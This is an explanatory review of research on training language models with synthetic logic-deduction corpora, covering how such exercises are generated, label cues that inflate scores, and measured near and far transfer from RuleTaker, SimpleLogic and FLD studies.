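# Does training language models on synthetic formal-deduction corpora improve their general reasoning?

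## What a synthetic deduction corpus is and what counts as transfer

A synthetic deduction corpus is a training set of computer-generated logic exercises. Each exercise has some facts, a hypothesis, a proof and an answer label. Since 2020, researchers have trained language models on such exercises, hoping that practice at deduction will carry over to exam questions, mathematics and perhaps programming.

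Synthetic corpora are appealing partly because a program builds each proof, so the right answer is known and the program can generate as many exercises as anyone wants. In *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues at Hitachi (2023) also argued that language models learn many facts from human writing but reason badly because it contains few good examples of step-by-step deduction. If so, supplying the missing examples should help. This is hard to test because a model's score can rise for reasons that have little to do with logic.

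### Validity, deduction rules and the axioms

A deductive argument is valid, on the definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Only the form matters. From "the kettle is on" and "if the kettle is on, the cat hides", it follows that the cat hides, and the step would be just as good with any other two statements in place of the kettle and the cat. Logicians call this pattern modus ponens:

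$$\frac{F \qquad F \rightarrow G}{G}$$

The rule that goes from "F" and "F or G" to "G" is invalid, because when F is true and G is false, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are in fact true. A valid argument with true premises is called "sound", but the exercises in these corpora don't require true premises. Many use nonsense on purpose so that a model can't rely on what it already knows.

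There are infinitely many valid rules, so a corpus can't include them all. But in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some", one can build them all from a small set of basic rules. Morishita and colleagues call these basic rules axioms, though many textbooks would call them rules of inference. Modus ponens is one of them, and another goes from "F and G" to "F". The syllogism from "if F then G" and "if G then H" to "if F then H" is not a basic rule, but one can derive it in a few steps: suppose F, use modus ponens to get G, use it again to get H, and conclude that F leads to H. Kurt Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation that every valid rule has such a derivation. This is his completeness theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) gives as "Every valid logical expression is provable." (His incompleteness theorems are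 about arithmetic and do not contradict it.) The theorem does not guarantee that a model which has practised the basic rules will find these proofs, some of which are long.

### A worked exercise

Here is a small invented exercise of the kind these programs produce.

Facts:

1. The teapot is magnetic and the cellar is dry.
2. If the teapot is magnetic, then the heron sings.
3. If the heron sings, then the ladder is hollow.
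4. If the heron sings and the moss glows, then the ladder is hollow.

Hypothesis: The ladder is hollow.

Proof:

- Fact 1 gives "the teapot is magnetic", by the rule that takes "F and G" to "F".
- "The teapot is magnetic" and fact 2 give "the heron sings", by modus ponens.
- "The heron sings" and fact 3 give "the ladder is hollow", by modus ponens.

Label: proved.

Fact 4 is a distractor, a fact that the proof does not need. It looks relevant, but nothing in the exercise establishes that the moss glows.

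Morishita and colleagues' generator builds the proof first and derives the exercise from it. It picks a deduction rule at random, then joins more rules to it until the tree reaches the target size. The leaves of the tree become the facts, the root becomes the hypothesis, and everything in between becomes the proof. The program then adds distractors and turns each formula into English by choosing a template, such as "If A, then B" or "A leads to B", and filling it with random words. The results can be very strange, and one published exercise includes the fact that "the monomer is calyculate and is inflectional".

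The same tree can yield any of the three labels. If the program changes the hypothesis to "the ladder is not hollow", the old proof refutes it and the label becomes "disproved". To get "unknown", the program deletes a fact that the proof needs, such as fact 3. The heron still sings, but the only remaining way to prove that the ladder is hollow is fact 4, which requires glowing moss. A model that had only learned to connect "the heron sings" with "the ladder is hollow", because the two phrases share a sentence, would wrongly answer "proved". Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, included distractors of this kind in their later corpus so that models would learn when a conclusion does not follow.

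### How a model could get the label without reasoning

A carelessly designed program might write 100,000 of these exercises, always making an "unknown" exercise by deleting a fact and a "disproved" one by putting "not" into the hypothesis. Without other precautions, the unknown exercises would be a little shorter than the rest, and a "not" in the hypothesis would nearly always mean "disproved". A model could count the facts, look for "not", and score much better than the one in three expected from random guessing. The teapot exercise has four facts and no "not" in its hypothesis, so the model would correctly answer "proved" without applying any rule of logic.

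A property like this, which predicts the answer without any reasoning, is a label cue. The two in the example are easy to weaken by varying the number of distractors and using negation in many different places. Others are harder to remove. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied simple puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. Adding a rule can make a new proof possible but never invalidates an existing one, so a puzzle with more rules is more likely to have the answer "true". In one of their random samples, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This cue results from how deduction works, so some version of it will appear in almost any randomly generated set of puzzles unless someone deliberately removes it.

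### Answer accuracy and proof accuracy

One safeguard is to ask the model for a proof as well as a label. Answer accuracy is the share of exercises for which a model gives the right label, and proof accuracy is the share for which it also gives a correct proof. The fact-counting model above could have respectable answer accuracy, but it would not produce a proof.

The two measures can differ widely. When Morishita and colleagues at Hitachi tested GPT-4 in 2023, it gave the right label for 52.4% of their exercises, but the right label with a correct proof for only 12.8%. Lucky guesses account for some of the difference, but not all of it according to the team, who read the model's output and found correct answers at the end of incorrect proofs. GPT-4 is now an old model and its scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they are a good reason not to rely on labels alone.

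Researchers can measure proof accuracy only on tasks that have a reference proof to check against. Most of the benchmarks they use to look for broader improvement score only the final answer. So the evidence tends to be weakest on the tasks that matter most for a claim about general reasoning.

### Near transfer, far transfer and the benchmarks

Near transfer is improvement on other logic exercises of a similar kind, such as those from a different generator. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that look different, such as mathematics or coding. There is no sharp line between the two. In natural language inference, for example, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles deduction but also requires some common sense. To get from "a woman is dancing" to "a woman is moving", the model must know that dancers move, which it does not learn from the exercises.

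Four terms come up often in these experiments. A base model is a language model that has been through pre-training, the long first stage of learning from general text, but has not been further trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce given outputs, which here are usually the proof and the label. Few-shot prompting places a few solved examples before the test question, without changing the model. Chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its final answer.

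The table lists the main benchmarks in the later sections. In RTE, the model decides only whether the second sentence follows from the first, while in SNLI and MNLI it also decides whether the second contradicts the first.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI, RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | People |
| HELP | The same, where the answer turns on words such as "all" or "no" | A program, starting from human sentences |
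| FOLIO | Is a conclusion true, false or unknown, given several statements? | People, using Wikipedia pages |
| LogicNLI | Does a statement follow from invented facts and rules? | A program, with human checks |
| RobustLR | The same, with small logical changes to the rules | A program |
| LogiQA | Multiple-choice logic questions about a short text | People, for civil-service exams |
| ReClor | Multiple-choice questions about the argument in a passage | People, for university admission tests |
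| AR-LSAT | Puzzles about ordering or grouping things under constraints | People, for the US law-school admission test |
| EntailmentBank | Build a proof from science facts to a conclusion | People |
| AbductionRules | Which missing fact would explain an observation? | A program |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | People |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | People |
| HumanEval | Write a short Python function that passes tests | People |
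| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Varied tasks that earlier models found hard, from logic puzzles to sarcasm | People and programs |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | People |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder MMLU with up to ten options | People, with some options from a language model |

LogicNLI, RobustLR and AbductionRules consist of short, formulaic sentences about invented facts, as do the training corpora, so a gain on one of them is closer to near transfer than the label "reasoning benchmark" suggests. In 2024 Morishita and colleagues left the training corpora out of their tests because, they said, models often overfit to superficial and statistical cues in them, but they kept these three benchmarks. FOLIO is a better test of whether the skill carries over to ordinary prose. Morishita and colleagues still classify it as needing no outside knowledge, whereas they classify LogiQA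 (they used version 2.0), ReClor and AR-LSAT as also needing common sense.

EntailmentBank is unusual because people wrote its proofs and a model has to produce a proof itself. The steps need not be strictly valid. Morishita and colleagues describe some of them as "rough entailment", which a sensible reader would accept but a logician might not. This makes EntailmentBank more realistic than the synthetic exercises but a less exact test of whether a model follows the rules.

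### Rival explanations for a better score

If a model's scores go up after it trains on a deduction corpus, it may have become better at deduction. At least four other explanations are possible, and each needs its own control experiment.

The model may have learned the templates rather than the logic. If every implication in training reads "If A, then B", the model might rely on that pattern and fail when the same implication is worded differently. Researchers can test for this by keeping the logic and changing the wording, ideally to sentences that people wrote. They can also build two versions of the corpus that differ only in the number of templates, and compare the models trained on them. The results need careful interpretation, because recognizing that "A leads to B" expresses an implication is a real skill, even if it has more to do with language than with logic.

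Zhang and colleagues used two controls for label cues. First, they balanced the data by discarding examples until half the puzzles with any given number of rules had the answer "true", so that counting rules no longer helped. Second, they tested the model on puzzles that a different random procedure had drawn from the same range of possible puzzles. A model that had learned to reason should do about equally well on puzzles from either procedure. On puzzles of the greatest reasoning depth, which had only two possible answers, BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 95.5% when the test came from the same procedure as its training data and 57.3% when it came from the other one. The second control is more useful, since balancing removes only the cues that someone has thought of. Label cues are mainly a worry for near transfer, because a cue such as the number of rules in a logic puzzle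 doesn't help with an ordinary word problem.

Answer format is a bigger worry for far transfer. A base model may work out an answer but fail to write it in the form the scoring program expects. Morishita and colleagues reported that LLaMA-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, scored 6.5% on BBH with no solved examples in the prompt and 60.4% with three. Three examples can hardly have taught it to reason, so most of the difference probably comes from format. Training on any corpus whose exercises end in a short label might close some of that gap. Few-shot prompting is a partial control, because the examples show the format to both the trained and untrained models. A stricter control would be to fine-tune a second model on material with the same layout but no deduction.

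A few hundred more training steps might change how a model behaves on a test, whatever the text was about. Researchers can check this by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training, with the same settings, on something else. The 2024 study includes a partial version of this comparison. The smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 42.8% on the logic benchmarks before any extra training and 43.7% after training on PARARULE-Plus, an older and simpler logic corpus, so extra training does not automatically produce a large gain. But PARARULE-Plus also consists of logic exercises, so the comparison doesn't show what the same amount of training on mathematics, code or ordinary prose would have done.

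A single experiment could control for several of these explanations. Researchers would keep a corpus's facts, hypotheses, templates and labels, but replace the proofs with ones whose steps don't follow from one another. A model trained on this altered corpus would get the same label cues, layout and amount of training. If a model trained on the real proofs did clearly better, the likely explanation would be their valid steps. However, training on invalid proofs might make a model worse than no training would, which would make the real corpus look better than it is.

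## 2020 to 2022: the first corpora and the discovery of label cues

In 2020 it was not yet clear that a language model could learn formal deduction from synthetic exercises, let alone that the practice would improve its reasoning elsewhere. Models scored very high on the first corpora, but within two years other researchers had shown that a high score was weak evidence that a model had learned to deduce.

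### RuleTaker

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) of the Allen Institute for AI asked whether a model could draw conclusions from rules written in English, without anyone first translating them into formal logic. They called their trained models RuleTakers, a name later used for the dataset as well.

Their program first generated a random set of up to 16 facts and nine rules. In one published example, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" takes two steps to prove. A solver then applied the rules repeatedly until nothing new followed, which produced a complete list of the provable statements and the number of steps each one needed. The program picked some questions from that list and some from outside it, kept the numbers of true and false answers equal, and turned everything into English, using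 three templates for the rules.

The dataset had only two labels, true and false, and a statement counted as false if the solver couldn't prove it. Logicians call this convention the closed-world assumption. Given only the rule that a car without gas doesn't work, a RuleTaker will, oddly, infer that the car isn't working, because nothing proves that it has gas. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) used a later version of the dataset that added "unknown" as a third label.

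Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to give the label without a proof. It was over 99% accurate on new sets of facts and rules from the same program. A model trained on questions that needed up to three proof steps scored 97.6% on five-step questions, compared with 37.2% when training was limited to two steps. The team concluded that transformers, the type of network behind all the models in this report, can act as limited "soft theorem provers". They claimed that the models gave the same answers as a formal reasoner would, but left open whether this was reasoning.

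Several of their tests showed that the match was imperfect. In one, they took questions with the answer "true" and deleted a sentence that the proof needed, which made the right answer "false". The model changed its answer 81% of the time. A theorem prover would have changed it every time, so in about a fifth of cases something other than the proof kept the model's answer at "true".

Crowdworkers also reworded the facts and rules. The best model not trained on reworded examples scored 66.6% on them, and 25.4% on questions that needed four steps. A model trained on other reworded examples scored 98.8%. The first model evidently depended a good deal on the wording of the templates, although some of the rewordings did not strictly imply the original facts. For example, one says that Charlie has "green teeth", from which the model should infer that Charlie is green.

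Two sets of rules from outside the generator gave better results. One was a textbook puzzle about which birds can fly, and the other described electrical circuits in four versions of increasing complexity. The model trained on the deepest proofs scored above 90% on all of these except the most complex circuit, where it scored 76.7% and a model trained only on one-step proofs scored 97.5%. Clark and colleagues traced most of the errors to a kind of question that their program hardly ever produced, and warned that gaps in a generator's output could leave a model with blind spots. They also used their usual procedure to write the questions about birds and circuits, so these tests changed the rules and vocabulary but not the method of choosing questions.

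A model trained only on questions whose answers appeared word for word among the facts scored 10.2% on four-step questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned to answer "false" to anything not stated in the facts, which was always correct in training.

### The artificial argument corpus

RuleTaker's tests were all puzzles about facts and rules. In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) tested whether practice at deduction helps with anything else. They trained GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, on synthetic arguments and then gave it benchmarks written by other people. They had in mind a critical-thinking course, where students do many simple exercises hoping to reason better in general.

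Each argument in their corpus takes a single step from its premises to its conclusion. The team expanded eight basic schemes, including modus ponens and the dilemma, to 71 by adding negations or compound terms. A program filled the schemes with names and descriptions from areas such as family relations, football fandom and shampoo use. In a typical text, every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James and no classmate of James is a classmate of Theodore, so no workmate of Brad is a classmate of Theodore.

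GPT-2 learned from these texts by predicting the next word, as in ordinary pre-training. The texts had no labels and every argument was valid, so the model had no label cues to exploit. But it was also not trained to recognize invalid arguments, and Betz and colleagues suggested adding contradictions and fallacies to a later corpus. They trained models of 117 million, 345 million and 762 million parameters on up to 36,000 arguments, mixed with an equal number of snippets from news stories and old books to limit overfitting.

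In the first test, models had to complete an argument whose conclusion was cut off. On schemes missing from its training data, the largest model supplied the right final term 85.4% of the time, up from 21.4% before training. When it also had to decide whether the term needed a "not", it scored 60.3%, up from 10.7%. This is good evidence of near transfer, but negation remained a problem. When the schemes, subjects and templates were all unfamiliar, the model completed 45.8% of the arguments correctly and gave the opposite of the right answer in 22.1%.

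Model size mattered too. The team wrote one argument by hand for the models to complete: every philosopher is mortal, Hermes is not mortal, therefore Hermes... After training on three schemes, none of which was the one needed here, the largest model answered "is not a philosopher" in all 100 tries. The smallest model, with the same training, gave that answer twice. Its other answers included unrelated claims, such as that Hermes was not an infrequent user of Neutrogena shampoo.

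For natural language inference, Betz and colleagues linked the two sentences of each test item with "Therefore", "This rules out that" or "This neither entails nor rules out that", and checked which link most increased the probability the model assigned to the second sentence. Accuracy on the GLUE diagnostics, a curated set of inference problems, rose by 5 to 17 percentage points depending on the model's size. On SNLI, the two smaller models gained up to 8 points, but the largest got worse. The team thought the largest model might already have learned everything in the corpus that was useful for SNLI, or that its starting score might have been high by chance.

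The harder benchmarks showed no gain. The team found no evidence of transfer to Argument Reasoning Comprehension, where a model must choose which of two sentences is the missing premise of an informal argument, and they reported no effect on LogiQA. The LogiQA result is weaker evidence against far transfer than it seems, because the benchmark was very hard for the models of the time. The best fine-tuned model scored 35% on its four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, so GPT-2 might have failed to improve whatever it was trained on.

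The gains in natural language inference also have more than one explanation. GPT-2 may have become better at deduction, or it may have learned what a word like "therefore" signals. The corpus is full of texts in which such a word introduces a conclusion that follows, and the test relied on the same kind of word. The published version of *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (Betz, Voigt and Richardson, 2021) reported one control, in which networks with the same structure but random starting weights gained nothing from the corpus. So the arguments helped only a model that already knew some English. A more informative control for the benchmark gains would have been a GPT-2 trained on the news and books alone.

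### SimpleLogic and the change of sampling method

By 2022, models had reached near-perfect accuracy on one synthetic corpus, and training on another had produced modest transfer. Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined what the near-perfect accuracy meant. They built SimpleLogic, a simpler version of the RuleTaker task that removes the difficulty of understanding varied language. Every puzzle is about Alice. The facts give her some adjectives, the rules have one fixed wording ("If proud and quaint, then careless"), and the question is whether another adjective follows. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and takes at most six steps to solve.

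Before training anything, they proved that BERT is capable of solving these puzzles. Their theorem states that for a BERT with $n$ layers there is a setting of the weights that solves every SimpleLogic puzzle of up to $n-2$ steps. The proof describes the weights. In the first layer, the network turns each rule into a list of numbers with room for three conditions and a conclusion, each with its own truth value. (Shorter rules get dummy conditions that are always true.) Every later layer carries out one round of deduction. The attention mechanism, which lets one part of the text draw on another, looks up whether each condition has already been proved somewhere else. It returns a value between 0.8 and 1 if so and between 0 and 0.2 if not. If $S$ is the sum of a rule's three values, the layer then sets the truth value of the conclusion to

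$$10\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(S-2.3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(S-2.4)]$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If all three conditions hold, $S$ is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If even one fails, $S$ is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The conclusion therefore becomes true exactly when it should. Zhang and colleagues programmed these weights into a standard 12-layer BERT, and it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. If a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, then, the network is not too small for the job.

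Picking SimpleLogic training puzzles uniformly from all possible puzzles doesn't work, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The training puzzles instead come from two procedures, either of which can produce any possible puzzle. Rule-Priority picks random facts and rules and then works out the answer. Label-Priority first decides which adjectives are true of Alice and then picks random facts and rules that agree with that decision.

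The table gives BERT's answer accuracy, in percent, by the number of steps. The altered Label-Priority procedure in the last row differs from the original only in that it tends to allow more alternative proofs.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
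| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The most damaging result is in the fourth row, where BERT, trained on Label-Priority puzzles, solved 99.9% of the two-step puzzles from that procedure but only 53.0% of those from the other, barely better than chance. Two-step puzzles are not hard, so difficulty can't explain the drop. Training on both kinds of puzzle didn't fix the problem either, since accuracy fell again after a small change to one procedure.

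Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned to reason. That conclusion is strict for the model in the second row, which still scored 96.0% on three-step puzzles from the unfamiliar procedure and may have learned something close to the right method for short proofs. But the result does weaken the case for inferring a general skill from a high score, because anyone who had tested these models only on new puzzles from the training procedure would have thought the task was solved.

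### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Part of what BERT had learned instead was the label cue that comes from counting rules. A very small case shows how this cue arises. Suppose that Alice is calm, the question is whether she is proud, and the only other adjective is "witty". Six single-condition rules are possible, such as "if calm, then witty". The answer is "true" if the puzzle contains "if calm, then proud", or both "if calm, then witty" and "if witty, then proud".

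Now draw the rules at random. With one rule, the answer is "true" in one case out of six. There are 15 ways to draw two rules. Five of them include the direct rule and one more makes the two-step chain, so the answer is "true" in six cases out of 15. The same counting gives the rest:

| Number of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of puzzles with the answer "true" | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

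If each number of rules is equally common, someone who answers "true" whenever there are three or more rules will be right 82.5% of the time without reading any of them.

In the Rule-Priority data, the cue is weaker for small puzzles and very strong for large ones. To show that BERT used it, Zhang and colleagues tested the model on Rule-Priority puzzles selected so that the number of rules did not predict the answer. Its accuracy on six-step puzzles fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. The same procedure generated these puzzles and the training data, so the natural explanation for the drop is the loss of the cue. Training on a balanced set raised accuracy on six-step Label-Priority puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the gap remained.

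Balancing true and false answers requires generating many more puzzles than are kept. The original sample had 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, but only about 170 of those had the answer "false", so an evenly split set could keep just 339. Puzzles with 38 rules were already almost evenly split, and 6,822 out of 6,860 could stay. Discarding the surplus alone would have left few large puzzles in the corpus. The team therefore generated 5.6 million puzzles to get 560,000, and balanced only those with 80 rules or fewer. Balancing puzzles with up to 110 rules would have required generating about 56 million.

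The number of rules is only one cue. More facts also make "true" more likely, while rules with more conditions make it less likely, since every condition has to hold. Combinations of cues predict the answer more strongly. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true". The share rose to 97.5% among those with an average rule length in a narrow range, and to 99.1% among those that also had 58 rules. In that last group, nine of every 1,000 puzzles have the answer "false", so a balanced selection keeps 18 and discards 982. A researcher would have to generate at least 55.6 times as many puzzles as the corpus needs to deal with just this combination of three cues. Zhang and colleagues argued that there are countless others, many too complicated for a person to think of, and that removing them all is infeasible.

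Zhang and colleagues' estimates of the computation needed assume that puzzles are generated at random and the surplus discarded, but other methods need less. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, made near-copies of SimpleLogic puzzles, changing a few facts or rules so that the answer flipped while the overall counts stayed about the same. In the combined data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.277 to 0.019, though they warned that a network might still exploit subtler patterns. The paired puzzles also raised accuracy on small Label-Priority puzzles by about 7 points on average, but only in models that had learned to write out derivations as well as answers. Learning the derivations itself raised accuracy by about 19 points. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT only on labels, so their result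 may be too pessimistic about corpora that include proofs.

Another check is to train a model on one corpus and test it on a corpus by different authors. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned on SimpleLogic did no better on other logic datasets, and that training on those datasets did not help with SimpleLogic, even though they cover the kind of logic it uses. Its authors suspected that the models had mostly learned statistical features of each dataset. Differences in wording could also have contributed, but either way the models had not learned a skill that transferred even to similar datasets.

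### Simple tasks without logic

Even a corpus with no label cues might be useful for reasons other than its logic. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (Wu, Li and Liang, 2022) examined this possibility using LIME, an earlier set of synthetic tasks modelled on deduction, induction and abduction. Each LIME exercise gives the model two of the following and asks for the third: a string of symbols, a list of substitutions, and the string that results from making them. In the deduction task, for instance, the model might get "A + B = A" with instructions to replace A with x and B with y, and have to write "x + y = x".

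Wu and colleagues compared LIME with tasks that involve no logic at all. In one, called Set, the model deletes repeated symbols, so that "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". In another it merely copies its input. They trained a small T5, a Google model with 60 million parameters, from random starting weights on each task, and then fine-tuned it on six practical ones: summarising news, answering questions about a passage, two kinds of translation from English into formal queries, converting Java code into C#, and predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction. They measured how much of the benefit of ordinary pre-training each synthetic task delivered:

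$$\frac{\text{score after synthetic training}-\text{score from random weights}}{\text{score after ordinary pre-training}-\text{score from random weights}}$$

| Starting point before fine-tuning | Average share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training on web text | 100% |
| A short run of training on Wikipedia | 77% |
| LIME | 67% |
| Set (deleting repeats) | 65% |
| Copying the input | 46% |
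| Random weights with the averages and spreads of a trained model's | 39% |
| Random weights with one group of settings lowered | 21% |

Deleting repeats was almost as good as LIME, so little of LIME's value for these tasks depended on logic. For the 39% figure, the researchers recorded the average and spread of each block of weights in a model trained on synthetic data, then filled a new model with random numbers to match. The new model inherited none of the first one's skills and was just easier to train. For the last row, they changed a single number, the starting value of the settings that scale the input to the attention layers.

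Results varied in ways the averages don't show. On questions about a passage, a model that had first been trained to copy got 26.1% exactly right, compared with 50.4% after LIME and 17.2% from random weights, so the choice of synthetic task mattered there. But a model trained on the Set task reached 48.3% on the same test.

These results don't transfer directly to the deduction corpora. None of the six tasks was a logic benchmark, and the models started from random weights, whereas GPT-2 and RoBERTa were already pre-trained and presumably needed better-scaled weights much less. Later work also suggests that synthetic data can do more than set the scale of the weights. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting with a small amount of data from formal languages and other simple algorithms, 0.1% to 0.3% of the total, improved the pre-training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters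 and left useful structure in their layers. Because none of that data came from proofs, a control corpus without deduction is even more necessary.

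## 2023: Formal Logic Deduction and its tests on T5

RuleTaker's proofs use only two deduction rules, both for "if" statements, and Betz and colleagues chose their argument schemes by hand. Morishita and colleagues argued that training on such limited sets of rules could restrict what a model learns, because real problems can require many others. In 2023 they built Formal Logic Deduction (FLD), a corpus based on the axioms of first-order logic. They trained T5 on it and tested the model on other synthetic corpora and on EntailmentBank, which contains proofs written by people.

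### The case for the axioms

Every valid rule can be built from the axioms, so a model that has practised them can in principle derive any rule it has never seen, unlike a model that has practised only syllogisms. Morishita and colleagues therefore concluded that training on the axioms should generalise better than training on any other choice of rules.

The drawback of the axioms is that they make proofs longer. A model has to derive each syllogism from them in several steps instead of applying it in one, so a proof that uses five syllogisms becomes very long. The axioms are therefore the best training material only for a model that can handle such lengths, and T5 handled long proofs badly.

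### How the generator builds an exercise

RuleTaker generated random facts and rules, then used a solver to derive what followed from them. That method gives the designer no control over which deduction rules appear in the proofs or how complex the proofs are. The FLD generator instead builds each proof from a list of permitted deduction rules, which the user supplies in a file. Several of the experiments below rely on replacing this file to produce a corpus with the same design but different deduction rules.

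The program grows the proof in two directions. In forward deduction, it picks a rule at random and makes the rule's conclusion the root of a tree, with the premises as the leaves. It then finds a second rule that has the root as one of its premises and joins it to the tree, so that the second rule's conclusion becomes the new root. The teapot exercise from earlier could have been built this way. The program would start with the rule that takes "F and G" to "F", which gives "the teapot is magnetic", then add modus ponens once to get "the heron sings" and again to get "the ladder is hollow". At this stage the program uses only letters, and the words come later. Forward steps continue until the tree reaches the required depth, which is the number of steps in its longest chain.

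Backward deduction adds branches. The program picks a random leaf and finds a rule whose conclusion matches it, so the leaf, previously a given fact, now needs its own proof. For example, the leaf "if the heron sings, then the ladder is hollow" could become the conclusion of a step whose premise joins that statement to "the moss glows" with "and".

With about ten axioms available, the proofs can take forms that RuleTaker's never do, such as proof by contradiction. In one published exercise, assuming that "the factotum does tinge" leads to the conclusion that the balbriggan is a Zinzendorf. Two other facts show that the balbriggan is not a Zinzendorf, so the factotum does not tinge. Several more steps establish that it is attributable and sclerotic.

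Next, the program fills in the formulas. The F in a rule can stand for any statement, so the program may replace it with a compound built from up to three simple statements using "and", "or" and "not", such as "not A, and B".

The program then adds distractors of three kinds, up to about 20 in total. A logical distractor is a near-copy of a formula the proof needs. If the proof uses "if A and B, then C", the distractor might be "if not A, and B, then C". A linguistic distractor changes one word of a needed sentence, so that a fact about the sun becomes a fact about a lion. For the third kind, the program generates a separate proof tree and adds its leaves to the facts. Conclusions follow from these facts, but they don't lead to the hypothesis, so a model that starts from them will take useless steps unless it looks ahead.

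In the more varied corpora, each type of formula has up to five English templates. These can nest, since the A in "A leads to B" may itself need a template. The words are chosen at random from a vocabulary of 5,000 for each part of speech, subject to rules of grammar.

The program then sets the label as in the teapot exercise, by keeping the hypothesis, negating it or removing facts the proof needs. Each label makes up a third of the corpus, so a model gains nothing by always giving the same answer. This balance does not remove subtler label cues like those Zhang and colleagues had found in SimpleLogic, and Morishita and colleagues did not report checking for them.

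They also found that in the first version of FLD, some exercises allowed the same hypothesis to be both proved and disproved. After they fixed this, the proof accuracy of a T5 trained and tested on FLD rose from 66.4% to 75.8%. The transfer experiments used the first version, so their FLD scores are probably somewhat too low.

### Transfer from one corpus to another

To test whether the axioms generalise, Morishita and colleagues trained a separate copy of T5-base, a small version of T5, for 20,000 steps on each of several corpora of 30,000 exercises. Each model wrote its proof one step at a time, in a form like "fact1 & fact3 -> The Earth has seasons", and finished with a label.

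They then trained each prover on 300 exercises from the corpus it would be tested on. The corpora divide proofs into steps of different sizes, so a prover that had seen no examples might fail only because its steps were the wrong size. Even the baseline T5 received this training.

The FLD generator produced three of the source corpora, which differed mainly in their deduction rules. One used RuleTaker's "if" rules, one used Betz and colleagues' critical-thinking rules, and one used the axioms. The table gives proof accuracy in percent.

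| Tested on | No corpus | RuleTaker | FLD generator, "if" rules | FLD generator, critical-thinking rules | FLD generator, axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 70.1 | 92.4 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| RuleTaker, reworded by people | 64.3 | 91.3 | 73.4 | 67.5 | 72.9 |
| RuleTaker, birds and circuits | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| FLD generator, "if" rules | 58.4 | 66.7 | 82.2 | 67.3 | 80.7 |
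| FLD generator, critical-thinking rules | 71.9 | 77.7 | 87.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| FLD generator, axioms | 54.7 | 54.5 | 67.9 | 63.7 | 79.1 |
| Average | 62.6 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 | 81.3 |

The axioms have the best average, but only by 2.8 points over RuleTaker, and the team ran each combination just once. Each average also includes a test on the corpus the model trained on, so it doesn't measure only transfer. RuleTaker's average is raised by the 92.4% that a RuleTaker model scored on RuleTaker. Without these matching tests, RuleTaker's average falls to 75.7% and that of the axioms rises slightly to 81.8%, which widens the gap to 6.1 points. This comparison is inexact because each model then has a different set of five tests.

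This still includes tests closely related to the training data, such as RuleTaker and its reworded version. Transfer between the RuleTaker and FLD families was uneven. Training on the axioms raised average accuracy on the three RuleTaker tests from 63.5% to 78.2%, while training on RuleTaker raised the average on the three FLD tests only from 61.7% to 66.3% and did not improve accuracy on the axioms.

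The axioms don't account for the whole gain on RuleTaker. The FLD corpus with only "if" rules did just as well on the first two RuleTaker tests, so the gain there came from something the FLD corpora had in common. The corpus with the axioms did better only on birds and circuits. That is the only row where proof accuracy is identical to answer accuracy for every model trained on a corpus, so the 85.0% may reflect labels alone.

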